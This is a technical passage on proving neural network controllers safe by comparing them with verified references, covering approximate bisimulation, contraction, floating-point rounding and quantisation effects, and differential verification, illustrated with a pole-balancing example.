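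A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so no choice of weights can make it equal a curved reference such as −0.6·sin x on any interval. Exact equality is realistic mainly when engineers construct the network to be equal, for example by merging neurons of a verified network that always compute the same value. In other cases they accept a weaker result. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) uses networks to approximate formulas for safe control, and guarantees that the loop is "close to safe and stable". More generally, Girard and Pappas call exact relations "restrictive and not robust" for systems that interact with the physical world.

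### References that jump

Many good references are discontinuous. A thermostat turns the heating fully on or off. A lookup table changes its output from one cell to the next. A predictive controller that steers around an obstacle may switch from passing on the left to passing on the right when the obstacle moves by a centimetre.

An on-off controller can also keep the pole in the safe set. It pushes with −0.6 if x > 0 and with +0.6 otherwise. From a positive lean of at most 1, the next lean is between −0.6 and 0.5, and from a lean between −1 and 0, it is between −0.5 and 0.6. The pole therefore never leaves the safe set, so this controller can also serve as a verified reference. Its command jumps by J = 1.2 at x = 0.

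A ReLU network is continuous, and no continuous function can follow a jump of size J with an error below J/2. To see why, let the reference approach the value a on the left of the jump and b on the right, and let v be the network's output at the jump itself. The triangle inequality gives

J = |a − b| ≤ |a − v| + |v − b|,

so v is at least J/2 away from a or from b. Say it is b. Just to the right of the jump, the reference is close to b and the network, being continuous, is close to v. Their difference there comes as close as we like to |v − b|, so the output error ε is at least J/2.

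For the on-off pole, ε is at least 0.6, which is as large as the push itself. The number of units does not appear in the proof, so a bigger network does not help. It can only squeeze the error into a smaller space. The network

0.6 − ReLU(kx + 0.6) + ReLU(kx − 0.6)

agrees with the reference except on a ramp of slope −k around zero. With k = 10 the ramp is 0.12 wide and the average error over the safe set is 0.018. With k = 1,000 the average error is 0.00018, which would look excellent in a training log. The largest error is still 0.6 in both cases.

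Both of these networks keep the pole up. On the ramp, their push lies between the reference's two pushes, and the next lean is never more than 0.6 in size. But a proof that used only the error bound ε = 0.6 would fail, because at a lean just above 0, a command 0.6 too strong would send the pole to −1.2. Near a jump, the direction of the error matters more for safety than its size.

One remedy is to let the network's output jump as well. Many networks, including those for ACAS Xu, compute a score for each possible action, and the program takes the action with the best score. The jump must then be in exactly the right place. If the network switches sides at x = 0.002 instead of 0, its error is the full 1.2 for every lean between those two values. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) describes this problem in a cruise-control network that chooses among three accelerations.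 Any numerical error changes the network's choice for some inputs near a boundary, so the paper checks whether the behaviour changes anywhere that matters for safety, rather than whether it changes at all. The other remedy is to choose a reference without jumps.

### Networks that read a different input

The equation N(x) = π(x) assumes that the network and the reference read the same x. A network that steers from camera images doesn't. Comparing it with a reference that reads the state takes a model of the camera, c(x, w), which gives the image of state x under conditions w such as lighting and background. Exact equivalence then means

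N(c(x, w)) = π(x)

for every state x and all conditions w. The network has to give the same command in sunshine and in rain, down to the last digit. And the proof can be no better than the formula for c, which nobody has for a real road or a real room.

Some cameras make exact equivalence impossible. If two states produce the same image but call for commands that are J apart, the network must give both the same command, and it is wrong by at least J/2 for one of them. The argument is the same as for a jump. Suppose the camera registers the pole's lean only in steps of 0.1. Within one step the reference's command varies by 0.06, so some commands must be wrong by about 0.03. Speed causes the same problem because a single image doesn't show how fast the pole is moving. A network that reads several frames in a row can recover the speed, at least roughly.

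A cleaner arrangement splits the network's job. One program estimates the state from the image, and both controllers read that estimate, so they can again be compared on the same input. The proof must still account for the estimate's error. Teuber and colleagues' model adds an error to the measured state, lets the controller choose a command, and then restores the true state before the plant moves. The loop becomes x′ = f(x, N(x + e)), where |e| is at most some δ. For the pole with N, a reading that is off by δ shifts the command by at most 0.61δ.

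One example is a robot that sets its velocity v once per second from its distance p to a wall, using v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10). A proof shows that it never hits the wall even if the distance reading and the velocity are each off by up to 0.25. The worst case is at the wall itself, where p is 0 but the robot reads 0.25, and the formula gives a velocity of about −0.256. Adding the worst velocity error leaves −0.006, so the robot still backs away. The manufacturer of a distance sensor can supply an error bound such as 0.25, but for a network that estimates the state from images, the bound has to come from testing or from a camera model, and the safety proof then depends on it.

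### What the processor computes

So far N has been a function on real numbers, but processors mostly compute with floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent. The binary expansion of 0.6 never ends (it begins 0.100110011), so a 32-bit program stores roughly 0.600000024 instead. So even if an engineer sets both weights of the two-unit network to 0.6 by hand, the running program differs from u = −0.6x at almost every lean.

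The reference has the same problem once it runs on a processor. A 32-bit program for −0.6x is exactly equivalent to a 32-bit program for the two-unit network, because for every x one of the two units is zero, and adding zero causes no rounding. But neither program is the controller in the safety proof.

In larger networks the order of operations also matters, because with rounding (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, the result is 0, because a 32-bit number as large as 2²⁴ has no digit left for the 1. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and also in 32-bit arithmetic if the two large numbers cancel first.

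The same effect occurs with small everyday numbers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and that next number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away.

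A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into pieces, adds the pieces in parallel and then combines them. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that, for language models, the split depends on the size of the workload, and servers group each request with whatever others are waiting. The order of addition can therefore change when the same request is repeated. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the serving software also matters, because it determines which inputs and stored results the GPU receives.

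A controller that handles one measurement at a time avoids the grouping problem, but its results can still vary on a GPU that adds numbers in whatever order they become ready. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, chose an input on the boundary between two classes, where a sum over 1,000 terms should be exactly 0. They ran the calculation 1,000 times and got answers up to about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ on either side of zero. When they deliberately tried different orders, the spread was about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the repeated runs had missed the worst orders. They could also influence the order by running another program on the same GPU. When that program multiplied matrices of a well-chosen size, inputs near the boundary were put in the class they wanted at least 82.7 per cent of the time. Inputs a little further away never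 changed class.

When a network's output varies from run to run on the same input, the control loop that contains it has several possible next states where the reference has one. If an observer can see the difference, the loop cannot be exactly bisimilar to a deterministic reference, however well the network was trained. This is true even when the difference is too small to affect control, such as a billionth when balancing a pole.

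Small differences can also matter when a system feeds its own outputs back in. Each word a language model chooses becomes part of its next input, so a tiny change that alters one close choice can alter everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always taking the most probable next word. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A control loop also has feedback, but its plant may damp such differences instead of amplifying them.

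Quantisation, which stores weights and signals as integers with few bits, makes larger changes on purpose to save memory and power. Suppose the pole's controller can store weights only in eighths. Then 0.59, 0.6 and 0.61 all become 0.625, so the network N and the reference, which differed after training, become the same function, −0.625x. The loop is now x′ = 0.475x, which is also safe, but the original proof for −0.6x does not cover it, so the rounded reference needs its own safety proof. Quantisation can do more harm in real networks. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) notes that the designer of an integer format has to trade the range of numbers it can hold against their precision, and that a number outside the range overflows.

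### Verified networks that fail when they run

Researchers have measured the effect of rounding mostly on image classifiers, where the usual certificate states that no image within a certain distance of a given image gets a different label. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such certificates can be false. They darkened certified images until the verifier barely accepted them, then tried tiny random changes to nearby images. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the same network, and found violations in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method of computing the network's convolutions, which also rounds the most, accounted for 32 of the 82. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later reported violations around unaltered test images.

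Szász and colleagues designed networks to make the gap as wide as possible. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they hid a unit that computes ω + 1 − ω, with ω chosen so that the result is 0 in one precision and 1 in a higher one. The wrong result scrambles the network's output. One of their networks labels 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, whose output depends on the order of addition, scored 0.11 per cent when it received images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it received them in tens, on the same GPU with the same software. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed the precision-dependent failure and the hardest order-dependent case, although the latter did not fail in any of the eight computing environments they tried.

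The same trick breaks the pole controller. Suppose the two-unit network with both weights at 0.6 adds 100,000,000 to the command in one layer and subtracts it in the next. In real arithmetic the output is unchanged, and a verifier would correctly report that the network equals the reference everywhere. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so adding a command between −0.6 and 0.6 leaves the sum at exactly 100,000,000. The controller therefore always outputs 0, and a pole that starts at 0.5 is lost after eight steps.

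Somebody has to plant such a trap deliberately, and ordinary networks do much better. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. On three normally trained classifiers he found false certificates, but only for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At distances used in practice, such as 0.3, his search found none. He then attacked the digit classifier by adding a constant of a million in the last hidden layer and a compensating term in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the running network labels differently. Using the same attack on the hardest of the three datasets, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent.

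These results are fairly reassuring for a manufacturer that trains its own controller, since rounding is tiny compared with training error, but not for one that buys a network from somebody else. The proof in real arithmetic looks the same in both cases, so the manufacturer cannot use it to tell which situation it is in.

Teuber and colleagues also found a problem in the reference specification itself. Suppose their robot can only drive towards the wall, and its rule allows any velocity v ≥ 0 that does not carry it past the wall within one control period. The rule is provably safe, but at the wall the only permitted velocity is exactly 0, and any positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier only delays the collision, because errors can add up and the robot cannot reverse. This design is therefore safe only with perfect precision, whereas a robot that can reverse tolerates errors easily.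 The team's real cruise-control specification had a similar weakness because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. They had to change it before any proof about rounding could succeed.

### Bringing the proof and the processor together

The most direct reply is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, testing eight leading software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong one on 3 per cent, and no usable answer on the rest. One of the test functions, x/(|x| + 1), should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at a number about three millionths larger. Manino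 and colleagues also cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove two ways of multiplying matrices equivalent once the inputs were larger than 10 × 10 × 10. This is a serious limit for equivalence proofs at the software level, since a network is mostly matrix multiplication.

Integers are easier to reason about because integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get this benefit on ordinary floating-point hardware. If every signal is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, then every correct sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. A computed sum that is off by less than half of s₀s₁ can be rounded back to the correct one, so all implementations agree exactly. The verifier can then analyse the same function that the processor computes. However, Teuber and colleagues point out that verifying quantised networks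 is PSPACE-hard, which puts it in a class of problems thought to be even harder than the NP-hard ones.

Fixing the order of operations removes the variation between runs. *DiFR* (2025) describes GPU routines that give identical results whenever the model, software and device stay the same. Anyone with the same set-up can then check an output by running the network again and comparing every bit. This is hard to arrange for a service that uses many kinds of GPU, but a controller that runs single-threaded code on one known chip has a fixed order with almost no extra work. Szász and colleagues expect practical verifiers to rely on a fixed order. If a verifier calculates its bounds in the same order as the deployed program, with the same precision and rounding rules, the bounds hold for that program. The program still rounds, so it differs from the real-valued reference, though always by the same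 amount at the same input.

The third approach leaves the proof in real arithmetic and adds the rounding error to it. Let N̂ be the program that runs, and let ρ be a bound on its distance from the real-valued network N. Then

|N̂(x) − π(x)| ≤ |N̂(x) − N(x)| + |N(x) − π(x)| ≤ ρ + ε.

Murray's new certifier keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-valued network and calculates ρ separately for all inputs in the region. No Lipschitz constant, however large, can account for rounding, which may shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The certifier rejected every certificate that his counterexamples had refuted, still takes only milliseconds per image, and loses few certificates on most of his models. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it does not. The theory also covers only activation functions that involve no rounding of their own, such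 as ReLU, and not smooth ones such as tanh.

Teuber and colleagues applied the idea to working controllers. They first proved how much error each control loop tolerates, then used a tool called Daisy to generate integer code whose rounding error provably stays within that limit. For the robot, the limit of 0.25 allowed numbers of at most 17 bits instead of 32 and cut the computing time from 68 clock cycles to 30. A cruise-control network with 256 ReLU units tolerated an error of 1.0 in its acceleration command, and allowing for that error increased the verification time from 2 minutes to 9. Verifying two networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft took 27 and 19 minutes, and these networks needed 42-bit numbers if all numbers had the same length. The proofs cover unlimited running time. They compare each network with a set of safe actions rather than a single reference command,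 but an equivalence proof could handle rounding in the same way.

The cruise-control code still needed 31 and 32 bits to guarantee an error below 1.0, which seems like a lot for such a loose limit. A guaranteed bound has to allow for the worst rounding at every operation, but in practice most of those errors are smaller or partly cancel. This pessimism hardly matters for a small network. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two-unit network N has a ρ of less than 0.0000001 over the safe set, so adding rounding to the 0.01 error left after training gives a total error against the reference of at most 0.0100001. A relation between the two loops that can allow an error of 0.01 can also allow this total.

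## Approximate bisimulation: equivalence up to a stated distance

Approximate bisimulation keeps the definition of bisimulation, except that the observations of two matched states may differ by up to a stated distance d, such as 0.01, instead of having to be equal. Girard and Pappas developed this idea in a single framework for discrete and continuous systems. The framework measures how far apart two systems can get, and exact equivalence is the case where that distance is zero.

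### Matching within a distance

A metric transition system is a transition system with a distance defined between any two observations. For the pole, the distance is the difference between two leans, |x − y|. For a drone, it could be the Euclidean distance between two positions. A set R of pairs (s, t) is an approximate bisimulation with distance d if every pair in R meets two conditions. The observations of s and t are at most d apart, and, as before, each system can match every step of the other so that the new states are again a pair in R. The two systems are approximately bisimilar with distance d if R also pairs every initial state of either system with an initial state of the other. If only the reference has to match steps, R is an approximate simulation.

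Every step must end in a pair from the same R, so the observations stay at most d apart no matter how long the run is. Labels must match exactly, so a step labeled with the command −0.59 does not match one labeled with −0.6.

The smallest d that works measures how different two systems are. Girard and Pappas define similar distances for simulation, traces and reachable observations, and a bound on the bisimulation distance also bounds all of these. As with the exact relations, the reachability distance would be enough for a safety proof, but nobody can compute it exactly for most infinite systems. For loops like the pole's, the bisimulation, simulation and trace distances are equal.

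### How safety transfers

Suppose the network's loop and the reference's loop are approximately bisimilar with distance d. If the network's loop reached an unsafe state, the reference's loop would be within d of an unsafe state at that moment. So if the reference's loop always stays more than d away from the unsafe set, the network's loop is safe too. For the pole, a lean of exactly 1 is still safe, so keeping the reference within |x| ≤ 1 − d is enough.

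This argument needs a bound that holds at every moment. Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, point out that some common methods for simplifying models instead use a norm that adds up the squared error over the whole run. That total can be small even when there is a short, large deviation, and one such deviation is enough to cause a crash. The average error in a training log has the same weakness.

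A larger safety margin allows a rougher approximation. Girard and Pappas wanted to show that a linear system with 100 state variables avoids an unsafe region, so they compared it with smaller systems that are easier to analyse. The proof failed with a six-variable version, even though the full system is safe, because the version's reachable states came closer to the unsafe region than the distance bound. The proof succeeded with a ten-variable version and took about 4 seconds, including calculating the bound, while computing the reachable states of the full system took 51 seconds.

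### The pole with a margin of a tenth

Let x be the lean in the loop with the reference u = −0.6x, and y the lean in the loop with a network whose output error is at most ε. Both loops start from the same lean. The reference gives x′ = 0.5x. The network's command is −0.6y plus an error of at most ε, so y′ is within ε of 0.5y. The gap e = |y − x| therefore obeys

e′ ≤ 0.5e + ε.

With ε = 0.05, a gap of at most 0.1 remains at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 after the next step. Starting from zero, the bound on the gap rises to 0.05, 0.075, 0.0875 and so on, but never exceeds 0.1. So the pairs with |y − x| ≤ 0.1 form an approximate bisimulation with d = 0.1, and it is enough for the reference to stay within |x| ≤ 0.9. It does so from any starting point in that range, because the lean halves at every step.

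The proof shows by induction that the network's loop stays in the safe set. While y is in the safe set, the error bound applies to the next step, and that step ends in the safe set again. The argument is therefore not circular, even if the error bound holds only inside the safe set.

The trained network N has an output error of at most 0.01 over the safe set, so d = 0.02, or 0.0200002 with rounding included. The real gap is smaller because d allows for the worst error at every step, while N's error shrinks with the lean. From a lean of 1, the reference takes the pole through 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and N takes it through 0.51, 0.2601 and about 0.1327, so the gap peaks at 0.0101. The margin also excludes some starting states from the certificate, such as a lean of 0.99, even though either controller brings the pole from there to about 0.5 in one step.

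### Bisimulation functions

For larger systems it is much harder to guess a suitable R. Girard and Pappas look instead for a bisimulation function V, which assigns a number to every pair of states. V(s, t) must be at least the distance between the observations of s and t, and whenever either system takes a step, the other must be able to take a step with the same label that does not increase V. The pairs with V(s, t) ≤ d then form an approximate bisimulation with distance d.

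For the pole with ε = 0.05, one such function is

V(y, x) = max(|y − x|, 0.1).

Halving the gap and adding 0.05 shrinks it if it is larger than 0.1, and otherwise keeps it at 0.1 or less. V also covers different starting points, so two poles that start 0.3 apart stay within 0.3 of each other, provided the network's pole stays where the error bound holds.

Girard and Pappas use the same form for two continuous-time systems. The first obeys ẋ₁ = −x₁ + w, where ẋ₁ is the rate of change of x₁ and w is an unknown input between 0 and 1. The second obeys ẋ₂ = −x₂, with no input. Their function is V = max(|x₁ − x₂|, 1). The first term accounts for the difference between the starting states, which fades, and the constant accounts for the difference that the input can sustain indefinitely.

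A bisimulation function bounds the gap between two systems much as a Lyapunov function bounds one system's distance from rest, though a bisimulation function may stay constant instead of decreasing. This similarity is useful because control engineers have good methods for finding Lyapunov functions. For stable linear systems without disturbances, the bisimulation function V can be the square root of a quadratic function, and a computer finds the coefficients by solving linear matrix inequalities, a standard kind of optimisation problem. With bounded disturbances, V also needs a constant, as in the examples above. Girard and Pappas prove that such a V always exists for two stable linear systems, so any two of them with bounded sets of starting states are approximately bisimilar with some finite distance. That distance may still exceed any margin the reference has.

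### Why a safe reference may not be enough

Now replace the reference by u = −0.1x. The loop becomes

x′ = 1.1x − 0.1x = x,

so the lean never changes, and a pole that starts in the safe set stays there. This reference is also provably safe. But the gap now obeys e′ ≤ e + ε. With ε = 0.05 it can grow by 0.05 at every step, and no finite d bounds it. A network that always pushes 0.05 too far to the right takes a pole from 0.5 to 1 in ten steps and loses it on the eleventh.

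The difference between the two references is contraction. If the reference's loop multiplies every gap by at most a, where a < 1, then e′ ≤ ae + ε and the gap never exceeds

d = ε/(1 − a).

*Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (Belamfedel Alaoui, Saharsh and colleagues, 2022) gives a version for nonlinear systems, with the bound L_u·r/(1 − L_x). L_x and L_u are Lipschitz constants that limit how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the input, and r is the largest difference between the two inputs. For the pole with its first reference built in, L_x = 0.5, L_u = 1 and r = 0.05, so the bound is again 0.1.

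| Reference | Factor a | Distance d if ε = 0.05 | Largest ε that gives d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6x | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| −0.3x | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| −0.2x | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| −0.1x | 1 | no bound | 0 |

All four references keep the pole in the safe set, but they tolerate very different amounts of training error. The plant multiplies gaps by 1.1, so the contraction has to come from the reference's feedback. Girard and Pappas reach a similar conclusion for linear systems. Differences between the stable parts of two systems only add to the distance, but in general an approximate bisimulation cannot bound the effect of a difference between the unstable parts. Their theorem for systems with unstable parts requires those parts to be exactly bisimilar.

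### Finite models of continuous systems

For systems with inputs, the corresponding property is incremental stability, which requires two trajectories that start apart but receive the same inputs to converge. After time t, the gap between them must be at most β(e₀, t), where e₀ is the initial gap and β tends to zero as t grows.

Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, proved that an incrementally stable system can be replaced by a grid. Choose a distance d, a time step τ, a grid spacing η and a tolerance μ for approximating the inputs, such that

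β(d, τ) + μ + η/2 ≤ d.

Then the system, observed once every τ seconds, is approximately bisimilar with distance d to a symbolic model whose states are the grid points. If the state space is bounded, the model is finite. The three terms are what remains of the previous gap after one time step, the error from using an approximate input, and the error from rounding the next state to the grid. Suitable values always exist because a long enough time step makes the first term smaller than d, and a fine enough grid and input tolerance then keep the sum of all three within d.

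When the reference −0.6x controls the pole, each step halves the old gap and there is no free input to approximate, so the condition becomes 0.5d + η/2 ≤ d, or η ≤ d. A grid with spacing η = 0.1 over the safe set has 21 points and gives d = 0.1. Each point leads to the grid point nearest to half its value, or to both neighbours if they tie. From 0.3, for example, the model can go to 0.1 or 0.2. These 21 states follow the pole's lean to within 0.1, though no finite grouping can match it exactly, and a computer can check them one by one.

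Pola and colleagues tried a version of the theorem on a hanging pendulum with friction. With a time step of 2 seconds and a grid spacing of 0.4, a model with 25 states represents all angles and speeds between −1 and 1 to within 0.25. They searched the model for a sequence of torques that makes the pendulum alternate between two swinging motions, then applied the sequence to the original equations. At each of the 12 steps, the pendulum was within 0.25 of its planned state. That is a loose tolerance for a range of 2, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens between steps.

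Unstable systems have no such models in general. Pola and colleagues give the example ẋ = x, where every trajectory except the one at zero grows exponentially. A model with countably many states has fewer states than there are real numbers, so at least one state must represent two different starting points. The trajectories from those points move apart without limit, so no single run of the model can stay close to both.

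The definition needs a further change for systems with disturbances. The ordinary version treats the control input and the disturbance alike, so it may count a step as matched because a helpful gust of wind is available, even though a controller cannot choose the wind. Pola and Tabuada (2007), in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, therefore use an alternating version of approximate bisimulation. For every control input in the model, the real system must have a control input such that, whatever the real disturbance turns out to be, some disturbance in the model keeps the two states matched. Pola and Tabuada require the same with the roles of the model and the real system swapped, and prove that incrementally stable systems with disturbances have symbolic models in this sense.

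### Chains of comparisons and larger systems

If A is exactly bisimilar to B and B to C, then A is exactly bisimilar to C. This transitivity fails for approximate bisimilarity at a fixed distance, because if A and B differ by at most 0.1, and so do B and C, then A and C may differ by as much as 0.2. Girard and Pappas prove that the sum of the two distances always bounds the distance between A and C.

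This matters when a manufacturer certifies in stages. Suppose it trains a network to within 0.05 of the reference −0.6x, and later trains a smaller network to within 0.05 of the first one. The smaller network may be 0.1 away from the reference, so d = 0.2 and the reference has to stay within |x| ≤ 0.8. After ten generations the total error could be 0.5 and d would be 1, so the reference would have to stay at x = 0. Comparing each new network directly with the original reference keeps these errors from adding up.

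States also no longer divide into separate groups, because a state can be close to two others that are not close to each other. Girard and Pappas's algorithm therefore works on pairs of states. It starts with every pair whose observations are at most d apart and repeatedly removes any pair with a step that has no match among the remaining pairs. This ends after finitely many rounds for finite systems but may never end for infinite ones, which is one reason to look for a bisimulation function.

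Replacing a component with an approximate copy takes more care than replacing it with an exactly equivalent one, because the engineer needs a new bound for the whole system. Girard and Pappas prove that approximations combine well when systems run side by side and synchronise on shared labels. But their result requires the labels to match exactly, so it doesn't cover a controller that sends its plant a slightly different number from the reference. For example, if one network is within 0.05 of −0.6x and another is within 0.05 of −0.1x, both have the same error bound as separate components. Inside the loop, however, the pole with the first network stays within 0.1 of its reference, while the pole with the second can drift away without limit.

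Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues give conditions under which approximate bisimulation carries over from the parts of a network of systems to the whole network. Their definition has a second tolerance, for the difference between the inputs of matched steps. Each part must also be incrementally stable with respect to its inputs, so that a small difference in those inputs causes only a bounded difference in its state. They illustrate the method with traffic congestion control.

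### Relations that are themselves neural networks

Quadratic formulas suit linear systems, and they require equations for both systems being compared. In *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead train neural networks to find the relation, using only simulators and known or estimated Lipschitz constants. They want to transfer any controller from a simple source system to a more complicated target while keeping their outputs within a chosen distance of each other. Unlike in the comparison of N with −0.6x, the plants also differ and the controller doesn't have to be a network.

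The method trains two networks, V and K. V takes a state from each system and returns a score between 0 and 1. A pair of states belongs to the relation if it scores at least 0.5 and the two systems' outputs are close enough. K takes both states and the source's command and computes a command for the target. The relation is an approximate simulation, which means the target has to match everything the source can do, but the source doesn't have to match everything the target can do.

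Meeting the conditions at sampled states does not prove that they hold between samples. Nadali and colleagues therefore lay a grid over pairs of states and over the source's commands, and require the conditions to hold at every grid point with a margin m. If V has Lipschitz constant L and every pair is within h/2 of a grid point, m ≥ Lh/2 is enough to cover the pairs in between. Similar inequalities account for K and the two systems. Training continues until all the conditions hold, and a theorem then guarantees that the relation is valid everywhere, but if training never reaches that point, it produces no certificate.

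One condition is stricter than necessary for the argument. It requires the score to rise by at least m at the next step from every grid pair that belongs to the relation with margin m, which is impossible for a pair that already scores more than 1 − m. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 + 2m at the next step would be enough. Nadali and colleagues report case studies on a vehicle and a double inverted pendulum.

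Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2025), in *Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer*, extend the method to systems with random noise. V is now a function that bounds the output distance, and its average after a step must be no larger than its present value. If a quantity is never negative and never grows on average, the chance that it ever reaches a level c is at most its starting value divided by c. This gives a lower bound on the probability that the outputs stay close for ever. Since the program estimates the averages from samples, the paper attaches a confidence of 99 per cent to each bound. It reports these results:

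| Source and target | Reported distance | Guaranteed probability | Runs beyond that distance, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with 1 state variable, car with 2 | 0.1 | 0.9467 | 3 |
| Car with 3 state variables, car with 5 | 1 | 0.9287 | 52 |
| Single inverted pendulum, simplified double one | 0.1 | 0.8567 | 867 |

For the larger car, a tool called SCOTS could construct a controller that avoids obstacles and reaches a goal in the three-variable model, but the five-variable model was too large for it. The method is appealing because the learned relation made it possible to transfer that controller to the five-variable model.

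The simulations fit the guaranteed probabilities, but the printed settings don't fully support the guarantees. For the small car, the paper's condition requires a margin of at least 0.012 at the grid spacing of 0.01, but the margin used was 0.001. For the larger car, the proof bounds the logarithm of 1 plus the distance by 1, so it supports a distance of about 1.7, not 1. The pendulum pair has six state variables, each with a range of 1, so a spacing of 0.001 gives 10¹⁸ grid points, too many for one graphics card to have tested in the 150 minutes that training took. In a fourth case study, on a ship with six state variables and a source with three, Nadali and colleagues give only simulations, because a guarantee would need too many samples.

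## Checking that two networks agree on the same input

All the bounds on the pole's trajectory depend on the output error ε, which is easy to find for the network N because its two weights are each off by 0.01. In a network with hundreds of units, the largest error could occur anywhere in the input region, so a program has to prove a bound on it. This is often needed when the reference is itself a network. For example, a manufacturer might test and verify a large network, then make a copy that needs less computing power by pruning it (deleting weights or whole units), quantising it or retraining it. The copy computes nearly the same function, so verifying it from scratch would repeat most of the work.

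### Three kinds of agreement

Let f be the reference network, g the copy and X a region of inputs. Teuber, Kern and Janzen (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, study three properties:

- ε-equivalence: the outputs f(x) and g(x) differ by at most ε for every x in X.
- Top-1 equivalence: f and g give their highest score to the same action for every x in X.
- δ-Top-1 equivalence: f and g give their highest score to the same action for every x in X where f has a confidence of at least δ.

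The confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns a list of scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1. The confidence in action i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all actions j.

Suppose the pole's motor can only push left or right, and a network scores the two pushes. At one pole angle, f gives left 0.52 and right 0.48, while g gives left 0.49 and right 0.51. Each score differs by only 0.03, but f pushes left and g pushes right. Two networks can also choose the same action with very different scores, such as 5 and 0 from one and 0.1 and 0 from the other. That difference matters if another program reads the scores, as in ACAS Xu when there are several intruders.

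If no score changes by more than ε, the gap between two scores changes by at most 2ε. The copy therefore chooses the same action as the reference whenever the reference's best score leads by more than 2ε. If the reference's confidence is at least δ, its lead is at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. So an error of up to 1.09 in every score cannot change the action wherever f's confidence is at least 90 per cent. In the example, f's lead of 0.04 corresponds to a confidence of only 51 per cent, so δ-Top-1 equivalence with δ = 0.9 does not require the networks to agree in that state.

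This property relies on the reference's confidence, which Teuber and colleagues consider trustworthy because the reference is already validated. But a controller is often least confident when it is about to switch manoeuvres. A safety proof would need a separate argument that either action is acceptable in those states.

### Joining two networks into one

To find ε, an engineer can build a single network that outputs f(x) − g(x). *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) gives the construction. The first layer stacks the weights of both networks, so that both receive the same x. In the later layers, the weights between the two halves are zero, so neither half affects the other. If one network has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values on unchanged. A final layer subtracts one output from the other. The largest norm of the joined network's output over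 X is the smallest ε for which the two networks are ε-equivalent. Xiang and Shao call this value the approximate bisimulation error, though it compares single outputs and involves no plant or sequence of steps.

An ordinary verifier can then bound the joined network's output. The reference doesn't have to be a network. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark in which the reference is a set of linear formulas, each with an error margin and a region where it applies. The candidate is a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A generative network replaces the camera and generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The combined network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, which makes it more realistic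 to verify whole regions. The proof covers only images that the generative network can produce.

The network in this benchmark needed an extra connection and layer because the competition's specification language could not relate outputs to inputs. A new version of the language, released in 2026, lets a specification refer to several networks at once.

### Following the difference through the layers

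Joined networks are exact, but the bounds that verifiers compute for them can be very loose. The pole shows why. Write its reference as a two-unit network,

R(x) = −0.6·ReLU(x) + 0.6·ReLU(−x),

and compare it with N(x) = −0.59·ReLU(x) + 0.61·ReLU(−x) for leans between −1 and 1.

| Method | Bounds on N(x) − R(x) |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals for each network, then subtraction | −1.19 to 1.21 |
| Linear bounds for each network, then subtraction | −0.595 to 0.605 |
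| Bounds on the difference, layer by layer | 0 to 0.02 |
| True range | 0 to 0.01 |

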